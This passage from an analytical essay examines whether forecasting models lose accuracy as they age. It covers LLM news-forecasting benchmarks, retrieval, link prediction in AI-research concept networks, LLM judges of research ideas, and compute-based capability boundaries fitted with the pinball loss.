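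Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for all eight models, whose known cutoffs range from that month to July 2024. Between 2021 and 2022, each model lost between 2.5 and 6.2 points on multiple-choice questions. The shared timing suggests that the cause lies in the questions or in training text the models have in common. Dai and colleagues suggest the training text, since many common text collections cover the years up to 2021 more fully than later ones. The questions could also be the cause, because GPT-3.5, which was used to filter them, has a September 2021 cutoff and may have treated questions about events in its training data differently from questions about other events.

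### Does access to news stop the decline?

If the models only lacked recent facts, supplying those facts should flatten the curve. Dai and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, a keyword search gave the model the five most relevant articles published no later than the day before the answer date, each cut to 512 words. Some runs also excluded articles published after a fixed date, such as March 2023. In the second test, the model received the article the question came from.

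| What the model received | What happened | What could still cause a decline |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Accuracy fell over time | Missing facts, fewer remembered answers, outdated language, changed questions |
| Retrieved news | Accuracy often rose, but the decline continued | All of these, plus searches that miss the useful article |
| The source article | Accuracy approached 90%, but most models still declined | Outdated language, changed questions or articles |

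The retrieval runs are good evidence that recent information makes predictions more accurate. Mixtral, one of the Mistral models, did better when its articles ran to a later date. Its accuracy dropped just after each date on which the articles stopped, compared with a run in which they continued. Llama 3 8B improved substantially with articles newer than its training cutoff, but older articles alone could make it less accurate. Retrieval also lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, perhaps because it had already learned a lot in training and irrelevant articles interfered with its answers.

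The continued decline in these runs doesn't show that the models had the facts and failed to use them. Five truncated articles can easily omit the fact that matters, and the search may have worked less well for some years than for others.

The source-article runs remove that problem, and Dai and colleagues conclude from them that the models' internal representation of language is out of date. But the questions may have become more ambiguous, or the answers more often wrong, and the check by four people was too small to show a change from year to year. Comparing old and new models of the same design on the same articles would settle the question, because outdated language could not be the reason for the decline if the new model declined just as much.

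*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of retrieval with less risk of leaked answers. It tested nine open models on 216 resolved Polymarket questions. The models could retrieve only Reddit posts written before the day preceding each market's close. Retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, and Qwen3-32B improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179. Retrieval made forecasts worse where Reddit offered only speculation.

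Users would probably see a smaller gain, because Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which an automatic check with access to the outcome had found strong evidence in the archive. The experiment also doesn't compare models at different lags after their training cutoffs. It shows that news improves a frozen model's forecasts, but with news those forecasts could still get worse every year at the same rate as without it.

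### Why questions from a forecasting site gave a rougher curve

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test called FreshBench, which uses questions from Good Judgment Open, a site where people forecast world events. The paper reports the accuracy of 34 models in two-month periods from 2023 to August 2024. Zhu and colleagues measure time from each model's release instead of its training cutoff, so the true lags since cutoff are longer than the ones they report.

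They conclude that accuracy declines after release and that stronger models decline faster. Dai and colleagues see large fluctuations in the same results. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 shows why both readings are possible. It averaged 60% on questions from before its release. In the eight periods from May 2023 on, it scored 39, 43, 41, 38, 48, 40, 35 and 36%. Most of the loss is a single drop from the earlier average, the kind that occurs when a model can no longer recall the answers. After that drop, its score fell 3 points in over a year, including a temporary rise from 38% to 48%.

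This also weakens the claim about stronger models. A model that remembers more answers scores higher before its release, so its score can drop more afterward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 63% before its release, then 48% and 23% in the next two periods, but the second drop came in July and August 2024, when most other models also did badly.

Dai and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to the questions. They argue that forecasting sites have few questions from early years, that many questions are poor, and that the mix of subjects changes. They checked this on a different collection, drawn from five such sites. Only 28% of 50 randomly chosen questions were well defined; one was whether "Jamaica beat Mexico", with no date. Their models' accuracy moved up and down with no clear trend, both on 12,438 true-or-false questions from the collection and on 3,232 that had passed a quality filter.

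That result only partly supports their explanation. The larger set was almost as big as the Daily Oracle sample they compared it with, so a shortage of questions can't be the whole reason. Poor questions and changes in the mix of questions may have hidden a real decline, or the smooth decline may come from something specific to questions that a language model writes from news articles. We can't tell which from these two datasets.

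### Newer models and ageing models

The models in both tests are now old, and newer systems forecast better on some benchmarks. That improvement is a difference between models, which appears in the columns of the drift matrix. It doesn't show how one model's accuracy changes as it ages, which appears in the rows, although people often treat it as evidence of this.

Most leaderboards are relevant to the first claim. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids leakage by asking only about events that are still open when forecasts are submitted. In its first results, language models trailed superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists ForecastBench's early Brier scores as 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.136 for the best model that hadn't seen a crowd forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) later claimed that its system performed indistinguishably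 from superforecasters on a ForecastBench question set. This progress is between systems, so it doesn't show how the 2024 models would perform today. ForecastBench could measure that if someone entered the same frozen models in every round.

Newer models also don't always predict better. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, which gave models only the question, Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score was 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1's on the same recent questions, a small but statistically significant difference. The scores of Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 were statistically indistinguishable.

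A leaderboard that covers a single period also mixes differences in forecasting skill with differences in how long ago each model's training data ended. *Forecast-Dojo* tests its models on events from 1 March 2026 onwards. On that date, GPT-5.6 Sol's official cutoff was two weeks old, GPT-5.4's was six months old and GPT-OSS-120B's was 21 months old.

### Models trained to forecast

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's forecasts directly. The model answers questions whose outcomes the trainers already know, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to good scores. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 models this way on about 52,000 questions written from news up to April 2025, the month the original models came out. They then tested the trained models on events from May to August.

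Accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened over the four months for both the trained and original models, though the trained models did better throughout. However, the months contain only 94, 85, 76 and 47 questions, and with 47 questions the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 7 percentage points. The later questions may also have been harder. The time since the training cutoff is also uncertain, because Qwen3 has no official cutoff and the models' most common answers when asked for it were October 2023 and June 2024.

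*AlphaBet* (2026) leaves a longer gap before the test events. It trains a version of GLM-4.5-Air released in July 2025, then tests both the trained model and the untrained original on events from March to May 2026. Because both have the same underlying knowledge, the comparison isolates the benefit of the training. Measuring how quickly that benefit fades would require repeating the comparison with other gaps.

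*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper fall. Models looked up prices and news available on a given date and predicted a share's return over the next 1 to 126 trading days. A forecast in the wrong direction scored 0, and one in the right direction scored up to 100, depending on how close the predicted return was to the actual one. Between the first test period (May to September 2025) and the third (March to June 2026), three leading models lost roughly 15 to 45 points. A simple momentum rule, which expects recent price movements to continue, stayed near 42. In the third period, it scored higher than GPT-5.6 (39), Claude Fable 5 (36) and GLM-5.3 (28).

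The steady momentum score suggests that the task didn't become harder in general. But the three models came out after the test period began, so part of the fall may be because they had memorized earlier prices but not later ones.

Guo and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using outcomes only up to December 2023. The original model predates every test question. The trained version scored 54.7 over the three periods, ahead of all the others, and its lead was largest in the last period. That may reflect lasting skill, but the lead could also have grown because the other models could no longer rely on remembered answers. The scores are also inflated because the researchers selected shares whose later movement matched the evidence available beforehand. On all 412 candidates from the last period, the trained model scored 35 and momentum scored 28.

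### A test with no visible drop

In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in current models. They asked 13 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict how American households would answer survey questions about spending, work, housing and expectations. Each prompt described a household, its recent answers and the state of the economy. Fable 5.1 had the smallest error on numerical answers, 12.2% lower than a persistence forecast.

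Accuracy was about the same on answers released before and after 16 February 2026, a date later than most of the models' cutoffs. Huang and colleagues also examined 454 answers released from 1 July 2026, after Fable 5.1's June cutoff, and plotted accuracy over time for the tasks with long records. They saw no systematic decline near the cutoffs. Memorised answers therefore probably contributed little to the earlier scores. This is plausible because few training documents would contain one household's survey response.

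This is a weak test of whether models lose skill as they age, because the prompt supplies the recent facts that an old model would lack, and a household's last answer is already a good guide to its next. The 454 late answers are spread over nine tasks, about 50 each, so a modest drop could go unnoticed. The answers are also dated by when they became public. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York holds back the main part of its survey for nine months, so some "post-cutoff" answers may describe what households thought or did before the cutoff. Even counting from publication, the latest data are only a few months past the newest models' cutoffs, which is too short a period to estimate a yearly rate of loss.

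## Can models trained on past AI research predict later research?

Researchers who forecast science often turn its literature into a network. Each concept, such as "decision tree", is a node, and a paper that mentions two concepts in its title or abstract adds an edge between them. In January 2020, for example, a paper about using a neural network to process microscope images connected "neural net" to "single molecule localization microscopy". Forecasting research then becomes link prediction. The model uses the edges up to some date to rank the unconnected pairs by how likely a paper is to connect them in the next few years.

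Models trained on past AI research are good at predicting which established concepts researchers will combine next. There is much less evidence that they can predict new topics, and failing to do so barely changes the score usually used to evaluate them.

### Ranking pairs of AI concepts

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, built a network from 143,000 papers on AI and machine learning posted between 1992 and 2020. A keyword-extraction program found 64,719 concepts in the titles and abstracts, and about 18 million pairs of these concepts appeared together. A 2021 competition used the resulting benchmark, Science4Cast.

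In the three-year version of the task, a model can train on pairs that were unjoined at the end of 2014, labeled by whether a paper had joined them by the end of 2017. It then receives the network from the end of 2017 and ranks 10 million unjoined pairs by how likely they are to be joined by the end of 2020. The score, AUC, measures how well the model ranks the pairs.

Krenn and colleagues compare ten methods across several versions of the task. The best AUC for predicting a single new link was 0.93. For pairs that at least three papers went on to join, it was above 0.995. The top methods fed hand-chosen features into a machine learning model, such as how many neighbours each concept had and how many the two concepts shared. Methods that learned their own features from the network did worse. Some learned models even lost to a rule with nothing to fit, called preferential attachment:

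score(i, j) = k(i) + k(j)

Here k is a concept's number of edges, so the rule simply bets on popular concepts.

The winning entry, which Lu (2022) describes in *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, combined decision trees with a neural network designed for graphs. Its most useful inputs were based on how many neighbours each concept had gained in the previous two years. These counts rise as the field grows, so Lu replaced them with ranks, whose distribution stays the same from year to year. This avoids the problem in the electricity example, where the random forest received inputs larger than any in its training data. Trained on links formed from 2012 to 2014, the combined model had an AUC of 0.903 on links formed from 2015 to 2017. This score slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Lu also used the later period to decide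 when to stop training.

None of these results shows how fast the models lose accuracy after their training cutoff, because there is no score from the training period to compare them with. Science4Cast also has one-year and five-year versions, but they change the training interval along with the forecast horizon.

### A network frozen in 2019

Gu and Krenn (2024) provide a better test of ageing in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*. They studied optics and quantum physics, so applying their result to AI requires an extra assumption. AI may well change faster, since Krenn and colleagues found that the number of AI papers per month was doubling about every 23 months.

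Gu and Krenn forecast citations as well as links. They took pairs of concepts that no paper had joined by 2016 and trained a neural network to predict, from 141 features of each pair, whether papers joining it would collect at least a given number of citations by 2019. They held back 15% of these pairs to test the network on the same period. They then applied the network, without retraining, to 10 million random pairs that were still unjoined in 2019 and checked its forecasts against citations in 2022. The network's parameters were three years old by the end of the test, but its inputs described the literature of 2019.

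The AUC was above 0.8 in both periods at every citation threshold, and usually above 0.9. With a threshold of 100 citations, it was 0.948 on the later pairs. But a pair that nobody joins gets no citations, so a network could score well just by predicting which pairs will be joined.

The harder task removes that advantage by using only pairs that did get joined. The network has to separate pairs with at least 100 citations from pairs with five or fewer. Its AUC was about 0.70 on the held-out pairs from 2016–2019 and about 0.67 on the pairs from 2019–2022, so it lost roughly 15% of its margin over random guessing (0.5).

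That is a modest loss over three years, but we can't attribute all of it to drift. The first score came from a random split, which usually raises scores, and the later pairs may also have been harder to separate. Gu and Krenn trained a second network on outcomes from 2019–2022 and used it to make forecasts from 2023. They report no score for it on held-out pairs from 2019–2022, so we can't calculate the excess loss.

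Four types of model also achieved AUCs above 0.9 on 27 variations of the original task, with training intervals of two to four years and forecasts one to five years ahead. In a further test, models trained on the 2014–2017 interval predicted outcomes in each year from 2018 to 2022 without retraining, and their scores fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. All of these forecasts started from the 2017 network, so the time since training and the forecast horizon increased together. The decline shows that outcomes five years ahead are harder to predict than outcomes one year ahead, but not how well the same model would have done in 2020 if given the 2020 network.

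A network trained to find pairs with at least 10 citations was slightly better at finding pairs with at least 50 than a network trained with a threshold of 50. Gu and Krenn suggest this may be because the lower threshold supplies more positive examples, or because citation patterns drifted as total citations grew. If citations keep rising, a fixed threshold gets easier to reach every year, which changes the outcome being forecast.

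### How a high AUC can hide missed topics

Both tests use a list of concepts that the researchers compiled after the date from which the models forecast. The Science4Cast list draws on papers up to 2020, and Gu and Krenn's on papers up to February 2023. Gu and Krenn included a two-word term only if it appeared in at least nine papers. If a term coined in 2021 is on their list, a model forecasting from 2019 already has a node for it, which reveals that the term will catch on. A real forecaster in 2019 would have no such node and couldn't rank pairs that include the term.

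Even when a new concept is supplied as a node, the model has little information about it. One Science4Cast team assigned the average features of recently introduced concepts to those missing from the training data. This raised the AUC by about 0.02, but because the missing concepts all get the same features, those features can't be used to predict which of them will become popular.

A made-up example shows how little such failures cost. Suppose papers join 1,000 pairs during the test period, of which 980 connect established concepts and 20 involve a new one. The model ranks each of the 980 above 95% of the pairs that stay unjoined, and puts the other 20 at the very bottom. Its AUC is

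0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.931

The model has missed every new topic, but its score is only 0.019 lower than it would be if it had ranked those 20 pairs as well as the rest.

The AUC also doesn't depend on how rare new links are. Lu counted about 2.1 billion unjoined pairs at the end of 2014, and papers joined 0.178% of them over the next three years. One of Gu and Krenn's networks, with an AUC of 0.94, can flag 83% of the pairs that reach its citation threshold while also flagging 10% of the others. If a model forecasting AI links had the same error rates and was given a million pairs, it would flag about 1,480 of the 1,780 that papers later join, along with almost 100,000 that they don't. Fewer than 1.5% of the flagged pairs would be correct.

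The top of the ranking can be much better than the AUC suggests. Gu and Krenn's highest-ranked pairs received more than a thousand times as many citations as the average pair, although the average was only 0.029. Someone who wants ten promising suggestions would learn more from how the first ten turned out than from the AUC.

Those successes may still be weak evidence that models can predict new ideas, because popular concepts tend to stay popular for several years. In Gu and Krenn's study, a single feature that measures how many neighbours two concepts share had an AUC of 0.888 on its own, compared with 0.948 for all 141 features. The most connected concepts in Science4Cast also include some that aren't research topics, such as "real world" and "experimental result", so a model gets credit for predicting that a paper will mention a technique alongside "experimental result" for the first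 time.

The pair "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" came first when Gu and Krenn ranked all pairs of concepts that were still unconnected in January 2023. They call this pair a very high-risk bet. I suspect it ranked first mainly because people write so much about each concept.

Popularity does change over longer periods. The most connected concept in the AI network was "decision tree" in 1994, "logic program" in 2000 and "neural network" in 2005. A three-year test may include no such change, yet someone forecasting the direction of AI research would most want to know about these changes.

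### Language models that judge research ideas

A language model can assess an idea from a written description, so the idea doesn't have to be a pair of concepts from a fixed list. In most tests, a model chooses between ideas or papers whose outcomes are known. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses 98,000 recent AI-related papers, includes a task in which systems generate the contribution of a later paper.

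In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. Each question describes a benchmark and two methods, and the model predicts which method scored higher. The model answers twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and gets credit only if both answers are correct, so random guessing scores 25%.

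Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 77.1% after training on these pairs, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without such training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast* is a misleading title for this result, because the training and test ideas have a similar mix of dates. The test shows that the model can judge unfamiliar ideas from years it has trained on. *SciImpact* (2026) also finds that small models can outperform much larger ones after training, there at judging which of two papers had more impact.

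Mule and colleagues' second test uses 705 pairs from papers published from 2024 on. Here the trained Qwen3 scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. It would be easy to read this as a 31-point loss of forecasting skill, but the tests differ in much more than their dates:

- The later pairs come from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.
- GPT-5 wrote the descriptions of the later ideas, to make their style differ from the training data.
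- The main test includes only pairs whose scores differ by roughly one, two or three standard deviations. The later test includes all pairs, however close the result.

GPT-5 wasn't trained on the earlier pairs, but its score fell too, by 15 points. About half of Qwen3's fall could therefore come from harder questions or fewer remembered results. The rest could come from the change in date, field or style of description, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

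The models' accuracy may also depend on signs of an idea's age. In the pairs with the largest differences in score, the newer idea is often better, and the trained models tended to favour it. Favouring newer ideas would help less on the later test if its ideas are closer in age.

A change of source doesn't always cause such a large loss. One version of Qwen3, trained to reason before answering, scored 67.5% on 1,750 pairs that another research group had collected from several fields, but 49.1% on the later test. Qwen3's cutoff is uncertain, so its original training text may include some of the papers, and the 2024 starting date doesn't guarantee that the outcomes were new to the models.

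### Award forecasts before and after a cutoff

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, compare two periods more directly. Their models had to say whether a paper at one of three language-technology conferences had appeared in the secondary "Findings" track, appeared in the main programme, or won an Outstanding or Best Paper award. The models could search an offline collection of earlier papers and their results. One set contained 197 papers from 2021–2024 and the other contained 122 papers from 2025. These are the scores of six of the 11 models:

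| Model | Papers from 2021–2024 | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.2% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 35.5% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.4% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.5% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 28.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 17.7 points, while five of the 11 models rose by more than 10 points. The fall is about three times its standard error, so luck in the choice of papers probably doesn't explain it. The model may have remembered some of the older awards, or the newer papers may have been harder.

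The rises are harder to interpret. Random guessing among four answers gets 25%, but Claude Opus 4.5 was right about only three of the 197 earlier papers, so it must have kept choosing the wrong category or often failed to answer. In a sample of 1,759 runs from across the benchmark, 28.7% reached the step limit before finishing. Part of a rise could therefore come from a model completing more of its runs.

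The mix of outcomes could matter as much. Suppose 20% of the earlier papers and 45% of the later ones were in the main programme. A model that always answered "main programme" would score 25 percentage points higher on the later papers without assessing any of them. Ye, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control for differences in difficulty or composition between the two sets. Publishing each category's share, the score from always giving the best single answer, and the number of unfinished runs for both sets would show how much of each change in score these factors explain.

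## Do links between training compute and benchmark scores hold for later AI models?

Training a model with more computing power (compute) usually raises its benchmark scores. Forecasters can fit a curve to this relation and use it to predict a planned model's score if they know its training compute. The curve is a forecasting model that stays fixed after fitting, so it goes out of date when developers find ways to get higher scores from the same compute.

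On five of six benchmarks, curves fitted to models from early 2025 still marked the upper limit of scores a year later. On the sixth, competition mathematics, newer models scored above the curve. The evidence for stability is weaker than it looks because the main measure of error barely penalises a curve that is too high.

### The boundary and its curve

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Most of these models are post-trained versions of a base model, which a company pre-trained on a very large amount of text. Post-training can include examples of good answers or practice on problems. A popular base model has more than a hundred such versions on the leaderboard, all with the same pre-training compute but widely different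 scores.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common approximation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The average score at a given level of training compute is a poor guide to what a competent developer could achieve, because it includes many models that were made carelessly or for specialised uses. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with that much pre-training compute do not exceed. They avoid using the single best score because it tends to rise as more people try, even if nobody's methods improve, and because it can depend on one unusual model. For example, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on hard mathematics problems,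 while the next-best version of the same base model scored 8%.

The boundary is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz), where z = log₁₀(compute) and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The curve starts at a floor of y₀ and levels off at a ceiling of y₀ + L. The slope β can't be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary. In an invented example, the floor is 10%, the ceiling is 70%, the midpoint is 10²³·⁵ FLOP and β is 2. The boundary is then 40% at the midpoint, 63% with ten times the compute and 69% with a hundred times.

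These are Zhang and colleagues' estimates for 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3 8B used:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | 83% |
| BBH | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% |
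| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 56% |

### Fitting a quantile with the pinball loss

An ordinary regression minimises squared errors, which would put the curve through the middle of the scores. To fit a high quantile, Zhang and colleagues use the pinball loss, which charges different prices for errors in the two directions. If r is a model's score minus the boundary, the loss at the 0.98 quantile is

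ρ(r) = 0.98 × r if the score is above the boundary, and 0.02 × |r| if it is below

If the boundary is at 50%, a model that scores 60% adds 0.098 to the loss, while a model that scores 40% adds only 0.002. The fit therefore moves up towards the best models, and weak models have little effect on it.

It stops moving up when about 2% of models remain above it. Suppose two models out of 100 are above the boundary and we raise it by a tiny amount d. The two models above save 2 × 0.98d = 1.96d, and the 98 below cost 98 × 0.02d = 1.96d. The saving and the cost are equal, so there is nothing to gain from moving further. (Zhang and colleagues smooth out the kink at r = 0 to make the fitting easier.)

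### Testing each fit on the next quarter

Zhang and colleagues divide the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fit a boundary to each of the first three periods and score it on models from the next period. They compare the sigmoid with three alternatives. The constant uses the same boundary for every model, regardless of compute. The binwise version uses a separate constant for each range of compute, and the I-spline is a curve that can rise in more complicated ways than a sigmoid.

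The table gives averages over the three tests and six benchmarks. Calibration error is the absolute difference between the intended 98% coverage and the actual coverage, measured within each range of compute.

| Boundary | Pinball loss on later models | Calibration error on later models |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00623 | 3.6 points |
| Binwise | 0.00500 | 2.8 points |
| I-spline | 0.00492 | 2.4 points |
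| Sigmoid | 0.00493 | 2.2 points |

The sigmoid had the lowest calibration error. On four benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro), its coverage of later models stayed within two points of the target. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the boundary also holds for the next generation of models. But on MATH, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many later models exceeded the boundary.

#### What an error of two points means

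Only 2% of models are supposed to exceed the boundary, so an error of two percentage points in coverage is large. If coverage is 96%, then 4% of models exceed the boundary, twice the intended share.

Coverage can be at most two points above the target, because it can't exceed 100%. A boundary set at a score of 100% for every model and benchmark would be useless, but no model could exceed it, so its calibration error would be exactly 2.0 points in every period, lower than the sigmoid's 2.2. Coverage within two points of the target therefore doesn't show that a boundary is in the right place.

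The pinball loss does penalise a boundary that is too high. If the average score is 40%, the useless boundary is 60 points too high on average and has a loss of 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's. I therefore rely more on the pinball loss, where the sigmoid is 21% better than the constant and tied with the I-spline. This is good evidence that compute still helps predict the best scores one quarter later.

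The averages can also hide large errors in parts of the curve, which Zhang and colleagues found were concentrated in a few ranges of medium to high compute. Some of this may be noise, since a single model above the boundary makes up 2% of a range with 50 models. But a forecaster interested in the most capable models would use the curve in the upper ranges.

#### How much change the test allows

Each fit includes models up to the end of one period and is tested only on the next three months, which leaves little time for methods to change. If the boundary rose by 3 points a quarter, it would look fairly stable in each test, but the fitted boundary would be 12 points too low after a year.

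Many later models also share a base model with earlier ones. Versions of Llama 3 8B account for 167, 113, 156 and 197 models in the four periods. The test therefore largely measures whether people could get higher scores from the same base model a few months later. The thousands of scores also cover far fewer distinct compute values, so they provide less independent evidence about the shape of the curve than one might expect from their number.

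Zhang and colleagues evaluate each boundary only on the compute ranges it was fitted to. This is a fair way to isolate changes over time, because errors can't come from extrapolating to other amounts of compute. But the results don't show whether a boundary would predict the scores of a model trained with ten times more compute than any before it, which is what many people want from a link between compute and capability.

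Results on the older version of the same leaderboard were very different. The boundaries for GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) rose sharply between the first two periods. By the third, all six benchmarks had levelled off, and extra compute made little or no difference on any of them except MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues think these benchmarks were too old or their questions had leaked into training data. Either way, a boundary fitted to the first period would have given poor forecasts within two periods.

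### Models released up to March 2026

Proteus-2k, a set of about 2,400 further models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated themselves, provides a stronger test. These models were released between April 2024 and March 2026, and none was on the leaderboard, which closed on 13 March 2025. For models released after that date, the boundary fitted to the leaderboard's last quarter can be up to a year old.

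Zhang and colleagues split these later models into two groups. The first contains new versions of base models already on the leaderboard, so it shows whether better post-training alone can exceed the old boundary. The second contains models from new families, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose developers could also have changed the pre-training data or the design.

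The old boundaries stayed above the best later scores on every benchmark except MATH, where several later models scored far above the boundary. The MATH boundary rose mainly for models trained with more compute, with little sign of a general improvement among those trained with less.

A year in which no new model broke through the boundary on five benchmarks is better evidence of stability than three tests of one quarter each. But about 2% of models should score above a good 98% boundary, so one that stays above the best scores could also be too high. The new models were also selected differently. Zhang and colleagues chose popular models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and recent releases from well-known laboratories. People who submitted models to the leaderboard had a reason to tune them for its six benchmarks, and that reason largely disappeared when the leaderboard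 closed. If later models were less specialised, their scores could stay below the boundary even if a determined developer could now exceed it.

New families are also a small part of the sample. Among 1,346 of the added models, grouped by base model, only 171 are based on Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 1B or SmolLM3-3B, which are all small models. Most of the rest are versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and earlier Qwen models.

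#### Size is not the same as compute

Zhang and colleagues also fitted boundaries that depend on a model's size and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

The second rise is consistent with a stable relation between compute and MMLU-Pro scores, because developers now train models of the same size on much more text. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 72B on 18 trillion, so the newer model took about nine times as much compute to train. A forecast based on size alone would miss this increase in compute.

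The boundary fitted to the leaderboard gives a mathematics score of 54% at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a 13-billion-parameter model reaches with about 13 trillion training tokens. Many newer models train on more tokens than that, and the two estimates come from different fits, so the 40-point rise isn't a clean measure of drift, but it does show that anyone who planned around 54% needed to update the figure.

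The curve can be updated without evaluating every model. Zhang and colleagues evaluated a subset of models that covered the whole range of compute and were most informative about the curve's shape. They recovered nearly the same boundaries at about 20% of the cost of evaluating every model, and at about 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

### Why mathematics moved

The curve counts only pre-training compute. If someone finds a better way to post-train Llama 3 8B and its best mathematics score rises from 20% to 35%, the compute on the horizontal axis is still 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The new version appears directly above the earlier ones, and the frozen curve is now too low. The distribution of inputs is the same, but P(Y | X), the chance of each score given the compute, has changed.

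Extra compute used while answering has the same effect. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, which can raise their scores but uses compute that pre-training figures don't include.

Post-training can move a boundary further on benchmarks where it contributes more to the score. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best versions built from them and found that post-training made the largest difference on IFEval and MATH and a much smaller one on the other four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the base models were already close to the boundary.

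A likely reason is that a model learns most of its factual knowledge in pre-training, when it is trained on far more text than it is afterwards. Mathematics is easier to improve later through reinforcement learning, because a program can check the final answer. The same applies to IFEval, since a program can count words or check a format.

The two benchmarks whose boundaries moved were those with the largest gains from post-training. The size of those gains is a better guide to where a compute curve might fail next than whether a benchmark tests reasoning or knowledge, because BBH and MuSR also test reasoning and their boundaries stayed much the same.

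Post-training may not explain all of the curve's movement in mathematics. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested small models given extra reinforcement learning, including DeepScaleR-1.5B and Skywork-OR1, on hard mathematics problems. The extra training did not substantially extend the range of problems they could solve, whereas newer families such as Qwen3 solved a wider range. New families can differ from old ones in pre-training data as well as post-training. Pre-training compute doesn't measure the quality of that data, so better data can also move the curve.

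Leaked answers are another possible cause. The MATH problems were published in 2021, so later models could have trained on them. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage in a newer benchmark, the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using 90 models, they checked whether those released after the exam did better on it than their scores on MATH-500, a set of MATH problems, would predict. They did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is very weak evidence about leakage from MATH itself, because all 90 models came out after MATH-500 and could have trained on it.

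The benchmarks differ even more clearly among the most advanced commercial models whose training compute is known or estimated. Scores on the hardest part of GPQA rose with compute, but scores on MATH and practice AIME problems showed no such pattern. Companies now rarely publish their compute, so this comparison includes far fewer models than the leaderboard results.

### Compute compared with other predictors

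Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested whether other information predicts scores better than compute does. They sorted 38 models from the same leaderboard by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They ran an expanding-window backtest with three splits, each time fitting a sigmoid to all the groups so far and testing it on the next.

The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) on later models, averaged over the splits and the six benchmarks. An RMSE of 0.10 means a typical miss of about 10 percentage points.

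| Predictor | What it is | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| PC-1 | A weighted combination of the model's scores on the other benchmarks | 0.068 |
| Elo | A rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer on the Chatbot Arena website | 0.080 |
| Compute | Logarithm of training FLOP, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it | 0.102 |
| Release date | The day the model came out | 0.146 |

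Predictions based on PC-1 or Elo use information that a real forecaster wouldn't have, because both can only be measured once a model is finished. We can estimate a planned model's compute and release date, but we would have to forecast its Elo rating before we could use it as a predictor.

Release date did worst because this test included small models as well as large ones. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.2 1B came out within days of each other in September 2024, but they scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro. Training compute easily separates the two models, while a forecast from the date alone gives both almost the same score.

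Some of the error may come from bad data. The table of scores gives Qwen2.5 72B only 1% on MATH Level 5, compared with 38% for the older Qwen2 72B. The most likely explanation is that the grading program couldn't read the newer model's answers, which no predictor could have accounted for.

#### Frontier models reverse the order

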